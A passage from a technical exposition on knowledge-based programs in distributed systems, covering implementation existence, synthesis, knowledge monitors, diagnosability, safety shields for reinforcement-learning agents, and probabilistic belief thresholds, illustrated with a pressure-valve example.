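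Halpern and Moses show a similar benefit for a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver. An ordinary program might keep sending the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The knowledge-based version stops once the sender *knows* that the receiver has the bit. If every message takes exactly five rounds, the ordinary program sends the bit ten times, because the first acknowledgement arrives after ten rounds. The knowledge-based version sends it only five times, because the sender knows after five rounds that its first message has arrived.

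### Several implementations, or none

A knowledge-based program can go wrong when the agent's actions affect the facts it tests. Fagin and his co-authors illustrate this with an agent that has a single bit, initially 0, which only the agent can change.

The program "Set the bit to 1 if you know that it will be 1 at some time" has more than one implementation. If the agent never sets the bit, it knows that the bit will stay 0, so the program requires it to do nothing, which is what it does. If the agent sets the bit at once, it knows from the start that the bit will be 1, so the program requires it to set the bit, as it does. Setting the bit at step 5 is not an implementation, because the agent would already know at step 0 that the bit will be 1 and so would have to set it then.

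No protocol implements the program "Set the bit to 1 if you know that it will never be 1." If an agent never sets the bit, it knows that the bit will never be 1, so the program requires the agent to set it. If the agent sets the bit at some step, it knows beforehand that it will, so the condition is false and the agent should not set the bit.

These two programs ask about the future, but an agent without a clock can have the same trouble with tests about the present. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs*, discuss an agent that cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0. The agent acts once, and if both conditions below are true, it may choose either action:

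- If K(x ≠ 1), set x to 3.
- If K(x ≠ 3), set x to 1.

The agent has the same local state before and after it acts, so it knows that x is not 1 only if x is never 1 in any run. If x can become 3 but not 1, the agent knows that x is not 1 and may set x to 3, but it does not know that x is not 3, so it cannot set x to 1. This is consistent, and so is the reverse, in which x can become 1 but not 3. The program therefore has two implementations, and its text gives no reason to prefer either.

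### When there is exactly one

Giving the agent a clock removes the ambiguity. At step 0, x is 0 in every run, so an agent that knows the time knows both that x is not 1 and that x is not 3. It may then take either action, and later changes to x do not affect what it knew at step 0.

In *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, Huang and van der Meyden (2013) prove that a program always has an implementation, and that all its implementations behave in the same way, if its tests contain no temporal operators and the agents have either clock semantics or synchronous perfect recall. The tests may concern what one agent knows about another. Fagin and his co-authors had earlier proved a similar theorem.

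The proof also shows how to construct the implementation. An agent that knows the time only has to compare the present point with other points at the same step, so we can evaluate the tests one step at a time. For the pipe with clock semantics, the procedure goes through the same sets of possible states as the model checker did, from {L0, H0} to {V}, and works out the agent's action at each step before moving on. In this example the sets do not depend on the agent's actions, but in general the actions chosen at one step determine which states are possible at the next. For perfect recall, Huang and van der Meyden add variables that store each past observation and then use the same procedure.

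Having a clock is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Knapp and colleagues describe a weaker condition, also due to Fagin and his co-authors, under which a program has at most one implementation. Whenever an agent does not know a fact, the system must be able to reach, no later than the present state, a state that looks the same to the agent but in which the fact is false. The agent's ignorance then never depends on something that can only happen later. A version of the sender's program meets this condition even though neither the sender nor the receiver has a clock.

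Without such a guarantee, an engineer has to find out whether an implementation exists. Under observational semantics in a finite system, this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if the tests contain linear temporal operators. Huang and van der Meyden point out that the problem is harder than its complexity class suggests. Linear-time model checking is also PSPACE-complete and works well in practice, but the known method for this problem has to guess an implementation from an exponentially large set before checking it.

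### Bounds for agents without a clock

For programs whose tests depend on one another, Knapp and colleagues propose a *constructive interpretation*, adapted from a method for analysing languages for embedded systems. It tracks two sets of states, those that the system must be able to reach and those that it may be able to reach. At first, the "must" set contains only the initial states, and the "may" set contains every state.

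A test K φ is certainly true if φ holds in every "may" state that looks the same to the agent as the current state, and certainly false if φ fails in some "must" state that looks the same. If a test is certainly true, the "must" set gains the states that its action leads to. If a test is certainly false, its action can no longer put states in the "may" set. Both sets eventually stop changing, because the "must" set can only grow and the "may" set can only shrink.

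Suppose the agent may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, may set x to 2 if it knows that x is not 3, and may always set x to 1. The last action has no condition, so x = 1 goes into the "must" set. The agent therefore cannot know that x is not 1, which rules out x = 3. This means the agent knows that x is not 3, so x = 2 must also be reachable. Both sets now consist of 0, 1 and 2, so the program has exactly one implementation.

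For the earlier program with two implementations, the process stops with 1 and 3 in the "may" set but not in the "must" set. A gap like this means that something may be wrong, but does not show what. The program may have several implementations, none, or a single one that the method misses. With a clock, the two sets always agree in the end.

An earlier method by de Haan and colleagues gives every program a meaning by assuming that all states are reachable and re-evaluating the tests until the results repeat. For the program with two implementations, the method produces an agent that does nothing. This result is not an implementation, because if x always stayed 0, the agent would know that x is neither 1 nor 3 and should act.

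Knapp and colleagues mention another way to run a program with a gap, which is to take only actions whose tests are certainly true. This is safe for the valve because the agent opens it only if the pressure is off in every "may" state that the agent can't tell apart from the current one, and these include all the states it could really be in. But the agent may leave the valve shut even when it knows enough to open it.

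### Deriving the protocol by computer

*Synthesis* is the automatic construction of a protocol from a specification. In *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, van der Meyden and Vardi (2013) solve this problem for one agent with synchronous perfect recall in a finite environment. The specification can be any formula of knowledge and time, and can include operators that quantify over possible futures.

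The algorithm considers an infinite tree with a node for every sequence of observations the agent could make. Each node is labeled with the agent's action and what it knows there. An automaton checks that the labels are consistent. For example, every state the agent considers possible must follow from one it considered possible a step earlier, and the specification must hold at the start. If some labeling passes, the algorithm returns a protocol that needs only finite memory; otherwise, no protocol meets the specification.

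The running time grows exponentially with the size of the environment and doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Synthesis from temporal formulas alone is already doubly exponential, even for an agent that sees everything, so adding knowledge does not raise the worst-case complexity.

Knowledge-based programs are a special case. Van der Meyden and Vardi translate a program into a formula requiring that, at every point, each test is true exactly when the agent may take the corresponding action next. For the pipe, this amounts to G(K off ↔ open). Their algorithm can therefore decide whether a program for one agent has an implementation, even if its tests concern the future. For the two programs that set a bit, it would find an implementation of the first and determine that the second has none.

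The algorithm can also find ways to gain knowledge by acting. In one of van der Meyden and Vardi's examples, an agent must always know whether a switch is on. The switch starts on, but it may turn itself off at any time if the agent leaves it alone. There is an indicator light, but when it is dark the agent can't conclude that the switch is off, because the light may be dark even while the switch is on. The agent can meet the requirement by flipping the switch at every step and counting the steps.

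This example also shows a problem with specifications that assume perfect recall. A device without memory can flip a switch at every step, but it cannot tell odd steps from even ones. It meets the specification only in the sense that someone with a full record of its observations would know the position of the switch. This may be enough if only the agent's behaviour matters, but not if the agent is, say, a reactor controller that has to warn an operator about radiation. Van der Meyden and Vardi solve this by requiring the agent to report what it knows at every step, so the protocol has to store that knowledge.

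With two or more agents, synthesis is undecidable in general. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved this for temporal specifications without any knowledge operators. Synthesis becomes decidable if every observation is broadcast to all the agents. It is also decidable if the agents form a hierarchy, in which each sees at least as much as the next, and the specification uses knowledge operators only positively. The rule G(open → K off) meets this last restriction, but G(K off → F open) does not, because it makes knowledge the condition for an action.

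Huang and van der Meyden avoid undecidability by considering only fixed-length programs whose tests have no temporal operators. They added the step-by-step construction to the model checker MCK, using binary decision diagrams to represent the sets of possible states. The tool replaces each test of knowledge with an ordinary condition on what the agent observes.

The muddy children puzzle can be solved by a program that tests knowledge. Several children can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. They all answer at once, each following the program "Answer yes if you know whether you are muddy, and no otherwise." If two children are muddy, each of them sees one muddy forehead and answers "no". When each hears the other's "no", both realise that they must be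 muddy too, and they answer "yes" in the second round. In general, if k children are muddy, the muddy children first answer "yes" in round k.

The table gives running times in seconds. DEMO can solve a closely related problem by listing all the states, but it does not derive programs.

| Children | DEMO | MCK, clock | MCK, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 71 | 2.0 | 13 |
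| 8 | 9,995 | 9.1 | 96 |
| 9 | over 36,000 | 20 | 484 |
| 10 | not reported | 57 | 1,240 |

In the clock version, the children can see a record of all previous answers, so they behave just as they would with perfect recall. With ten children, limiting memory to what the task needs made the calculation more than 20 times faster.

In a second experiment, agents in a ring can crash, and the leader is the highest-numbered agent that has not crashed. Each agent repeatedly tells its neighbour the highest number that, as far as it knows, could still be the leader's. With three agents, MCK derived ten steps of the protocol in 36 seconds under clock semantics, but took over seven hours to derive eight steps under perfect recall. Huang and van der Meyden also worked out by hand when an agent knows that agent 3 is no longer the leader, for example when it receives a message that could have reached it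 only if agent 3 had crashed. They confirmed these conditions by model checking, then used them in a protocol that runs forever, which they verified by hand. Once the crashes stop, all surviving agents agree on the right leader within two steps.

Another approach obtains the program from a mathematical proof. Bickford, Constable and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures*, use the proof assistant Nuprl, in which a proof that a suitable program exists also contains instructions for building it. They derive a knowledge-based program for sending a sequence of bits over a network. Joseph Halpern and Lenore Zuck had already shown that many published protocols for this task implemented such programs. The Nuprl method does not limit the size of the system, but a person has to guide the proof.

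### Testing what would happen otherwise

When every message is certain to arrive, the sender that transmits its bit five times is still wasting four messages. It could stop as soon as it knows that the receiver *will* get the bit, which suggests this program:

if K(F received) then stop, else send

Halpern and Moses show that this program has no implementation. If the sender sends the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not send it. If it never sends the bit, the bit will never arrive, so it should send it. The program appeared in a draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, where the problem went unnoticed for several months. The rule "Vent the pipe unless you know that the pressure will go off" would have the same problem if nothing but the maintenance agent ever vented the pipe.

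The sender needs to know whether the bit would arrive *even if it sent nothing now*. An ordinary "if … then" fails here as it did for the job applicant. Whenever the sender is about to send, the "if" part is false, so the statement is trivially true and the program stops the sender from sending.

Halpern and Moses therefore use a counterfactual, as Finkbeiner and Siber do. They consider runs that match the actual run up to now, in which the sender does nothing at this step and everyone follows the protocol afterwards. If the sender has not yet sent the bit and its protocol is to send it only now, the bit never arrives in these runs, so the sender should send it. Once the bit has been sent, it will arrive even if the sender does nothing more, so the sender should stop. The resulting protocol sends exactly one message.

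These alternative runs break the protocol, so they are not among the runs it generates. If we simply add them to the system, the sender no longer knows which protocol it is following. Halpern and Moses solve this by giving rank 0 to the runs that follow the protocol and a higher rank to all others. The agent *believes* whatever is true in the lowest-ranked runs that fit its local state. As long as everyone follows the protocol, these beliefs are true and match what the agent knew in the original system. The program then tests beliefs about counterfactuals instead of knowledge.

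If messages take at most five rounds to arrive, the sender can sometimes avoid sending anything. Suppose the program tests whether the receiver would eventually have a correct belief about the bit, instead of whether the bit would arrive. One implementation sends a message only if the bit is 0. If the receiver has heard nothing after five rounds, it concludes that the bit is 1.

Suppose instead that the line is less reliable. It can lose any finite number of messages but must deliver one if the sender keeps sending forever, and the receiver never replies. A protocol that sends the bit at every step works, but it does not implement the counterfactual program. The sender could skip any one message without harm, because infinitely many would follow, so the program never requires it to send. Halpern and Moses compare the sender to someone who can always put off the washing-up for one more day.

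The protocol "Send at the first step, and after that send only if you sent at the previous step" avoids the problem. If the sender skipped one message, it would never send another, and the bit might not arrive. Each message is therefore necessary, and the protocol implements the program. In normal operation it sends the bit at every step, as the failing protocol does, and the two differ only in what the sender would do after missing a step.

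## Enforcing the rule while the agent runs

Engineers often have to work with an agent that already exists or is still learning, so they cannot derive its program from the rule. They can instead put a guard between the agent and the valve to allow or block each attempt to open it.

### A monitor for knowledge

The simplest guard uses a *knowledge monitor*. Bollig builds one from a model of the system. After each observation, the monitor updates the set of possible states and checks the fact against it. When the question is "Is the pressure off now?", the monitor returns "yes" if the pressure is off in every state in the set, "no" if it is on in every state, and "unknown" otherwise. The guard lets the valve open only if the answer is "yes".

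| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge shows "low" | unknown | yes | yes | yes |
| Gauge shows "high" | unknown | no | no | yes |
| No gauge | unknown | unknown | unknown | yes |

What the monitor enforces depends on whose observations it receives. If it receives only the guesser's observations, which consist of a step count, it keeps the valve shut until step 3. If it can read the gauge itself, it allows the guesser's attempt at step 1 in run L and blocks it in run H. The valve then never opens under pressure, but the guesser still doesn't know that the pipe is safe when the valve opens. As with the mechanical interlock, this satisfies the plain rule but not the knowledge rule, unless we treat the guesser and the monitor as a single agent.

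The answer about the present pressure can change, as it does at step 3 after "high". Bollig's monitors usually answer questions about the whole run, such as "Does the pipe ever come under pressure?" A "yes" or "no" to such a question is final, because further observations can only rule out more runs. The answer can also stay "unknown" forever. Without a gauge, for example, the agent never learns whether the pipe started under pressure, because runs L and H look the same to it at every step.

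### Whether an answer can ever come

Before installing a monitor, an engineer should check that it can give an answer. For faults, this means checking the earlier requirement G(f → F K P f), known as *diagnosability*. The table compares four of Bollig's small systems, including those from earlier sections. In each, the observer sees the signals p and r but not the error, and in a run without an error it sees p forever.

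| System | What the observer sees if an error occurs | When it knows of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p at the error and one step later, then r forever | Two steps later |
| 2 | p forever | Never |
| 3 | No signal at the error, then p forever | Immediately |
| 4 | p for any finite number of steps, then r forever | When r appears, with no limit on the delay |

A *diagnoser* with delay D is an alarm that sounds only if a fault has occurred, and always sounds once D steps have passed since a fault. Bollig and colleagues prove that such an alarm exists if and only if the observer knows of every fault within D steps. If an alarm with no false positives sounds, every run that fits the observations contains a fault, so the observer knows that one has occurred. So no device using the same observations can detect faults sooner than the knowledge monitor.

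For a given D, a checker can decide in polynomial time whether a diagnoser exists. It searches for two runs, one with a fault and one without, that are still indistinguishable D steps after the fault. System 4 has such a pair for every D, although every fault in it eventually becomes detectable.

This can happen only because the model of System 4 has a fairness condition. In a finite system where every path is a possible run, faults that are always detected are detected within some fixed delay. Without a fixed limit, a faulty run and a fault-free run could look alike long enough for the same pair of states to occur twice. The two runs could then repeat that stretch forever, and the observer would never learn of the fault. System 4 contains such a loop, but its fairness condition rules out runs that stay in it forever. An engineer who needs an alarm by a deadline should not rely on such a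 condition.

An agent about to act usually needs to know that a fault has *not* occurred. Bollig shows that, for a single observer, this task is equivalent to detecting faults. If the observer detects every fault within D steps, then while no fault has occurred, it knows that none had occurred by D steps ago. For example, if the agent always learns two steps later that the gauge on the pipe has failed, then after reading "low" it has to wait two steps to know that the gauge was working when it took the reading.

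The equivalence fails when there are several observers. In another of Bollig's systems, an error causes a brief signal that only one of two observers sees, and either observer could be the one who sees it. One of them always learns of the error, but before the signal neither can be sure that no error has occurred, because the other may already have seen a signal.

*Monitorability* applies to any question about a run, but it guarantees less. It requires only that, whatever the observer has seen so far, some continuation would settle the question. For the question "Does an error ever occur?", Systems 1, 3 and 4 are monitorable and System 2 is not. If a run of one of those three systems has no error, the monitor outputs "unknown" forever, because an error could still occur. Some questions are not monitorable even for an observer that sees everything. For example, if the system may do anything,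 no finite record can settle whether a gauge will show "low" infinitely often.

### Shields

Opening the valve in the pipe example changes nothing else, so the guard has to consider only the present. In general, an action that is safe now may leave the agent with no safe action later. A *shield* takes this into account. It assigns to each possible-state set the actions that the agent may take next, and it permits an action only under two conditions:

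- The action is safe in every state in the set.
- Whatever the agent observes next, it will still have a way to stay safe from then on.

The *winning region* consists of the possible-state sets from which the agent can stay safe. One way to compute it is to start with all the sets that contain no unsafe state, then delete any set from which every action could lead to a set already excluded. Each deletion may require others, so the procedure repeats until no more sets need to be deleted.

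Suppose the maintenance agent can also start a pump, which bursts unless the agent opens the valve at the next step. Starting the pump does no immediate harm, so a guard that looked only at the present would always allow it. The shield does not:

| When the agent tries to start the pump | Possible-state set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | {L0, H0} | Block, because the gauge may show "high" at step 1 |
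| Step 1, after "low" | {L1} | Permit |
| Step 1, after "high" | {H1} | Block |
| Step 1, no gauge | {L1, H1} | Block, because opening the valve at step 2 may be unsafe |
| Step 2, any agent | {L2}, {H2} or {L2, H2} | Permit, because the plant vents the pipe at step 3 |

If the agent started the pump at step 0 and then read "high", it would have to choose between opening a valve under pressure and letting the pump burst. But at step 2, it may start the pump even if it knows the pipe is under pressure.

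An agent can also get stuck somewhere safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can enter one of three regions. The first is safe but has no path to the goal, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small risk of disaster. A shield that only prevents harm blocks the third region but lets the agent enter the first. Carr and colleagues therefore use shields that also keep the goal within reach, though these still can't make the agent go there. An agent that keeps trying all the permitted actions will reach the goal with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

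### Shields for agents that are still learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties. Without a shield, it has to take some harmful actions before it learns to avoid them. Carr and colleagues tested shields with five learning algorithms in six simulated grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The table shows how often agents using one of these algorithms, REINFORCE, broke the safety rule over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds. An episode can contain at most one violation.

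| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

An agent that has always had a shield has never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield blocks. When Carr and colleagues switched the shield off suddenly, the agents had to learn these consequences by taking the actions. Phasing the shield out by gradually lowering the probability of applying it worked much better but did not prevent every violation.

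The shield also helped the agents learn their tasks, because episodes no longer ended early in a crash. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The benefit was smaller in a world where the agent has to evade a faster robot. An agent moving at random there reached the goal in about 1 percent of episodes without a shield and 8 percent with one.

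Carr and colleagues also tried giving agents the possible-state set as an extra input, without a shield. This sped up learning but did not keep the agents safe. The set shows where the agent may be now, but the agent still has to learn what its actions lead to.

### When the model is wrong

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) stresses that the winning region does not depend on the transition probabilities or the agent's rewards, so a shield can be built from a model that specifies only which transitions and observations are possible. Carr and colleagues prove that if the shield only has to prevent harm, the model may include transitions that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can. As with extra runs under the knowledge rule, extra transitions only make the agent more cautious.

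If the shield must also keep a goal within reach, extra transitions in the model can cause problems too. Suppose the goal is to open the valve, and the model wrongly includes a chance that the plant will vent the pipe at any step. The shield may then let the agent enter a state where the pipe stays pressurised unless the plant vents it, and wait there for venting that never happens. This kind of shield needs a model that contains exactly the transitions that can occur.

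The model must also describe the observations correctly, including when they arrive. If readings reach the agent one step late, the set of possible states has to include every state the system could have reached since the gauge produced them. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) designs shields that allow for delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

An engineer who doesn't know the transitions can estimate them from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that can see the full state. The method learns a set of models that fit the sampled transitions, then builds a shield on that set. If the engineer also doesn't know which transitions are possible, the method needs a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. With too few samples, the set of models is so large that no shield can guarantee the required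 level of safety.

### When the shield permits nothing

The agent at the valve can always wait safely, but an aircraft rolling along a taxiway may not be able to. If every action is unsafe in some possible state, the shield cannot allow any of them.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested Carr and colleagues' type of shield on four simulated systems. The agents could misperceive their state, so the same observation could come from several states. Scarbro and Mangal ran each test 200 times and counted a run as stuck if the shield blocked every action.

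| System | States | Possible observations | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing a pole | 82 | 82 | About 97 to 99 percent of runs safe, none stuck |
| TaxiNet, steering an aircraft by camera | 16 | 16 | Almost all runs stuck from the first step |
| Obstacle, crossing a grid | 50 | 3 | About 98 to 99 percent of runs stuck |
| Refuel, crossing a grid with limited fuel | 344 | 29 | Too many possible-state sets to compute a shield |

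In CartPole, an observation almost identifies the state, so the possible-state sets stay small. TaxiNet has as many observations as states, but its camera system makes so many errors that no possible-state set is in the winning region. The shield treats a state with a probability of one in ten thousand the same as one with a probability of 49 percent. For the same reason, even a tiny chance that the gauge sticks on "low" keeps the valve shut until step 3.

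Scarbro and Mangal's own shield uses estimated probabilities, which a later section covers. At its safest setting on TaxiNet, it reduced the share of stuck runs to 21.5 percent, but 25.5 percent of runs failed.

Groups of agents that cannot communicate face the same problem, because each has to allow for everything the others might do. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each robot on a grid its own shield. Each shield tracks the situations that fit what its robot has seen, and no combination of moves the shields permit causes a collision. The table gives results on a 4 × 4 grid for robots that choose at random among the permitted moves. "Range" is how many cells away a robot can see.

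| Robots | Shield | Range | Collision | Shield has no safe move to offer | All robots reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | – | 73% | – | 27% |
| 2 | Strict | 2 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Permissive | 2 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | Permissive | 0 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | None | – | 97% | – | 3% |
| 3 | Strict | 2 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | Permissive | 2 | 0% | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | Permissive | 1 | 0% | 41% | 26% |

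Both shields prevented every collision, but the strict one did so largely by keeping the robots in place. Two robots with the strict shield reached their targets less often than two with no shield. It is therefore hard to judge a shield from a record of zero accidents without also knowing how often the agents finished their tasks. The permissive shield did far better when the robots could see farther, because each shield then had to allow for fewer situations.

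A designer who knows the layout can sometimes make up for missing observations. In one of Yang and Yoshida's examples, two robots see nothing, but their shields can count steps. The designer specifies a sequence of safe positions, and the shields guide both robots to their targets without a collision.

### When there are too many possible-state sets

A monitor needs only the current possible-state set, which it updates as the agent runs. A shield of the kind described here must account in advance for every set the agent might reach, and the subset construction can produce exponentially many. This made Refuel infeasible for Scarbro and Mangal.

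Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the problem into parts and compute a separate shield for each. For example, they split a maze into quadrants. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block a step into a trap there. If the agent could be in either of two quadrants, it may take only actions that both shields permit.

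Dividing the environment cut the computing time for a 10 × 10 maze from 598 seconds to 55. A 20 × 20 maze took 1,605 seconds with division, while the undivided method had not finished after 100,000 seconds. The largest environment of known size that Carr and colleagues handled by dividing it has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that the undivided method could handle. This is a smaller gain in environment size than the two orders of magnitude they describe.

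Agents with the divided shields never broke the safety rule. They succeeded in 75 percent of runs while learning, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield and 25 percent for agents with none. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95 percent of runs. Carr and colleagues chose the divisions by hand to suit each environment. They suggest that a program could find suitable divisions by looking for groups of states with few transitions between them.

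## Acting when the action is probably safe

If the gauge has any chance of being wrong, an agent that must be certain has to wait until step 3. An engineer who can't accept the delay can replace certainty with a threshold, such as "Open the valve only if it is at least 95 percent likely to be safe." This rule has two possible meanings, and an agent can satisfy one while breaking the other.

### A noisy gauge

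Suppose that one pipe in five starts under pressure, and that the gauge gives the wrong reading one time in ten, whatever the pressure. The agent acts at step 1, as soon as it has read the gauge. Its *degree of belief* that the pressure is off is the probability of that fact given its local state. Out of 1,000 pipes, we can expect:

| Reading | Pipes | Pressure off | Pressure on | Degree of belief in "off" |
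|---|---|---|---|---|
| "low" | 740 | 720 | 20 | 0.973 |
| "high" | 260 | 80 | 180 | 0.308 |

The degree of belief depends on how common pressure is as well as on the gauge. If four pipes in five started under pressure, a reading of "low" from the same gauge would support a degree of belief of only 0.692. The logic in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* can express the probability that an agent's test returns "Yes" in a given state, such as the 0.9 probability that the gauge shows "low" on a safe pipe. The agent cannot calculate from that number alone how likely the pipe is to be safe.

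Under the *belief rule*, the agent must have a degree of belief of at least 0.95 every time it opens a valve. Under the *pooled rule*, at least 95 percent of the valves it opens must be safe to open. An agent that opens the valve on "low" and leaves it shut on "high" obeys both rules, since 97.3 percent of its openings are safe.

Now suppose the agent also opens the valve on one in ten of the "high" readings, chosen at random. It then opens 766 valves, of which 728 (95.04 percent) are safe, so it still obeys the pooled rule. But it breaks the belief rule 26 times, each time on a pipe that is more likely than not to be under pressure. Of those 26 openings, 8 are safe and 18 cause accidents, which raises the total number of accidents from 20 to 38.

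An agent can obey the pooled rule without looking at the gauge. Suppose it picks three out of four pipes at random and opens them at step 3, when they are certain to be safe. It opens the rest at step 1, when 80 percent are safe. Overall, 95 percent of its openings are safe.

The pooled rule is easier to audit, because an inspector only has to count openings and accidents. To apply the belief rule, the inspector needs a model of what the agent could have observed and how likely each observation was. But the pooled rule gives little protection to whoever is standing next to a particular valve. Zamir and Moses mention criminal trials, where a judge may convict only if she believes the defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt. Under a pooled rule, a court could convict someone it thought innocent if the evidence in enough other cases was strong.

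### Average belief equals the success rate

Zamir and Moses study how the two rules are related, using a protocol based on an example by Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle. Alice and Bob should fire together if Alice's "go" bit is 1, and neither should fire if it is 0. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. When Alice fires, the probability that both fire must be at least 0.95.

If the bit is 1, Alice sends Bob two messages in the first round and fires in the third, whatever she hears in between. If Bob receives at least one of her messages, he replies "Yes" and fires in the third round. Otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire. Both of Alice's messages get lost with probability 0.01, so the protocol succeeds with probability 0.99. When Alice fires, she is in one of three situations:

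| Alice has received | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

In the last case, Alice fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. The protocol still meets its requirement because this case is rare.

Alice's average degree of belief when she fires is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, the same as the protocol's success rate. Zamir and Moses prove that this is always so under the conditions described earlier, chiefly that the agent performs the action α at most once per run and that the fact φ is independent of its random choice:

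probability that φ is true when the agent performs α = expected degree of belief in φ when the agent performs α

We can prove this by taking the cases in which the agent acts and grouping them by its local state. In each group, the share of cases where φ is true equals the agent's degree of belief in φ, because degree of belief is defined as that share and the decision to act does not change it. The overall success rate is the average of these shares, weighted by how often the agent acts in each local state.

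An agent that obeys the belief rule therefore also obeys the pooled rule with the same threshold, since an average of numbers that are all at least 0.95 is at least 0.95. An average also cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it, so an agent that achieves a 95 percent success rate must sometimes have a degree of belief of at least 0.95. With the noisy gauge, no strategy for acting at step 1 can make 98 percent of openings safe, because the agent's degree of belief never exceeds 0.973.

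The theorem also shows how to improve a protocol. If Alice no longer fires after hearing "No", the success rate when she fires rises from 0.99 to 0.99899. She loses no successes, because Bob never fires in those cases.

### How often the agent must be confident

An agent can obey the pooled rule even if its degree of belief almost never reaches the threshold. Zamir and Moses prove this with a construction that we can adapt to the pipe. Suppose 95 percent of pipes are safe and the agent opens every valve. In 1 percent of runs, always with a safe pipe, the agent receives a signal that proves the pipe is safe. In the other 99 percent it receives nothing, and its degree of belief is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495. Its success rate is exactly 95 percent, but its degree of belief falls just short of the threshold in 99 percent of its openings. By making the signal rarer, we can bring the share of openings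 that meet the threshold as close to zero as we like.

The agent in this example only just misses the threshold, however. A high success rate limits how often the agent can act with a much lower degree of belief. Zamir and Moses show that if the success rate is at least 1 − δε, then the agent's degree of belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a share 1 − δ of the cases in which it acts. Otherwise, its degree of belief would fall more than ε short of certainty in more than a share δ of those cases. The average shortfall would then be more than δε, which is impossible because the average shortfall equals the failure rate, which is at most δε.

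Setting δ equal to ε gives a simpler statement. If the success rate is at least 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent has a degree of belief of at least 1 − ε when it acts. Zamir and Moses call this "probably approximately knowing". For example, a success rate of 99 percent requires a degree of belief of at least 0.9 in at least 90 percent of cases. Alice exceeds both bounds in the firing protocol, where her degree of belief is at least 0.99 in 99.1 percent of cases.

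An inspector can choose δ and ε separately to suit the question. For example, if at least 95 percent of an agent's openings are safe, it can have had a degree of belief below one half in at most 10 percent of those openings. The agent that opens on one in ten "high" readings has a degree of belief that low in 3.4 percent of its openings.

### When a random choice breaks the link

That agent's random choices satisfy the independence condition because they do not depend on the pressure. Of the 260 pipes with a "high" reading, 80 are safe, as are 8 of the 26 it opens, which is the same share.

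The condition can fail if the fact depends on the agent's choice. For example, Zamir and Moses's agent performs α with probability one half. Whenever it performs α, its degree of belief in the fact "The agent is not performing α" is one half, but the fact is always false. So acting only with a degree of belief of at least one half does not guarantee a success rate of one half.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose that opening the valve at step 1 always floods a drain at step 2, and that nothing else floods it. Suppose also that the agent opens the valve at random in one run out of a hundred. In the local state where it chooses, its degree of belief that the drain will stay dry is 0.99. It therefore obeys a belief rule with a threshold of 0.99, even though it floods the drain every time it opens the valve.

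One remedy, as before, is to have the agent record its random choice before it acts. Another is to rewrite the rule to use the probability that the drain stays dry *given that the agent opens the valve now*. That probability is zero, so the new rule forbids opening the valve.

### Choices that have no probability

The calculations so far assume that one pipe in five starts under pressure. Suppose instead that the previous shift decides whether to leave a pipe under pressure, and nobody knows how it decides. Computer scientists call this a *nondeterministic* choice, meaning that the model includes the options but not their probabilities.

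*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (Pucella 2014) gives an example of the problem. Alice picks either a fair coin or a double-headed one, by some unknown method, and tosses it repeatedly. Because her method is unknown, the probability that the coin is double-headed is undefined, even after a hundred heads in a row. If we knew that she picks the double-headed coin with probability *a*, it would be *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)/2¹⁰⁰). This is almost 1 for any ordinary value of *a*, but about one half if *a* is 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the model does not exclude such a value.

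The standard solution comes from Halpern and Tuttle's *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries* (1993). They treat all nondeterministic choices as made by an "adversary" and define probabilities only after fixing those choices. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* uses a version in which the modeller divides the runs by their initial nondeterministic choice and gives each part its own probability distribution.

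In the firing protocol, if Alice's bit is 1 with probability one half and Bob receives no messages, his degree of belief that she will fire is about 1 percent. If the bit is nondeterministic, there are two separate systems, one in which Alice certainly fires and one in which she certainly does not, so no single number describes what Bob should believe.

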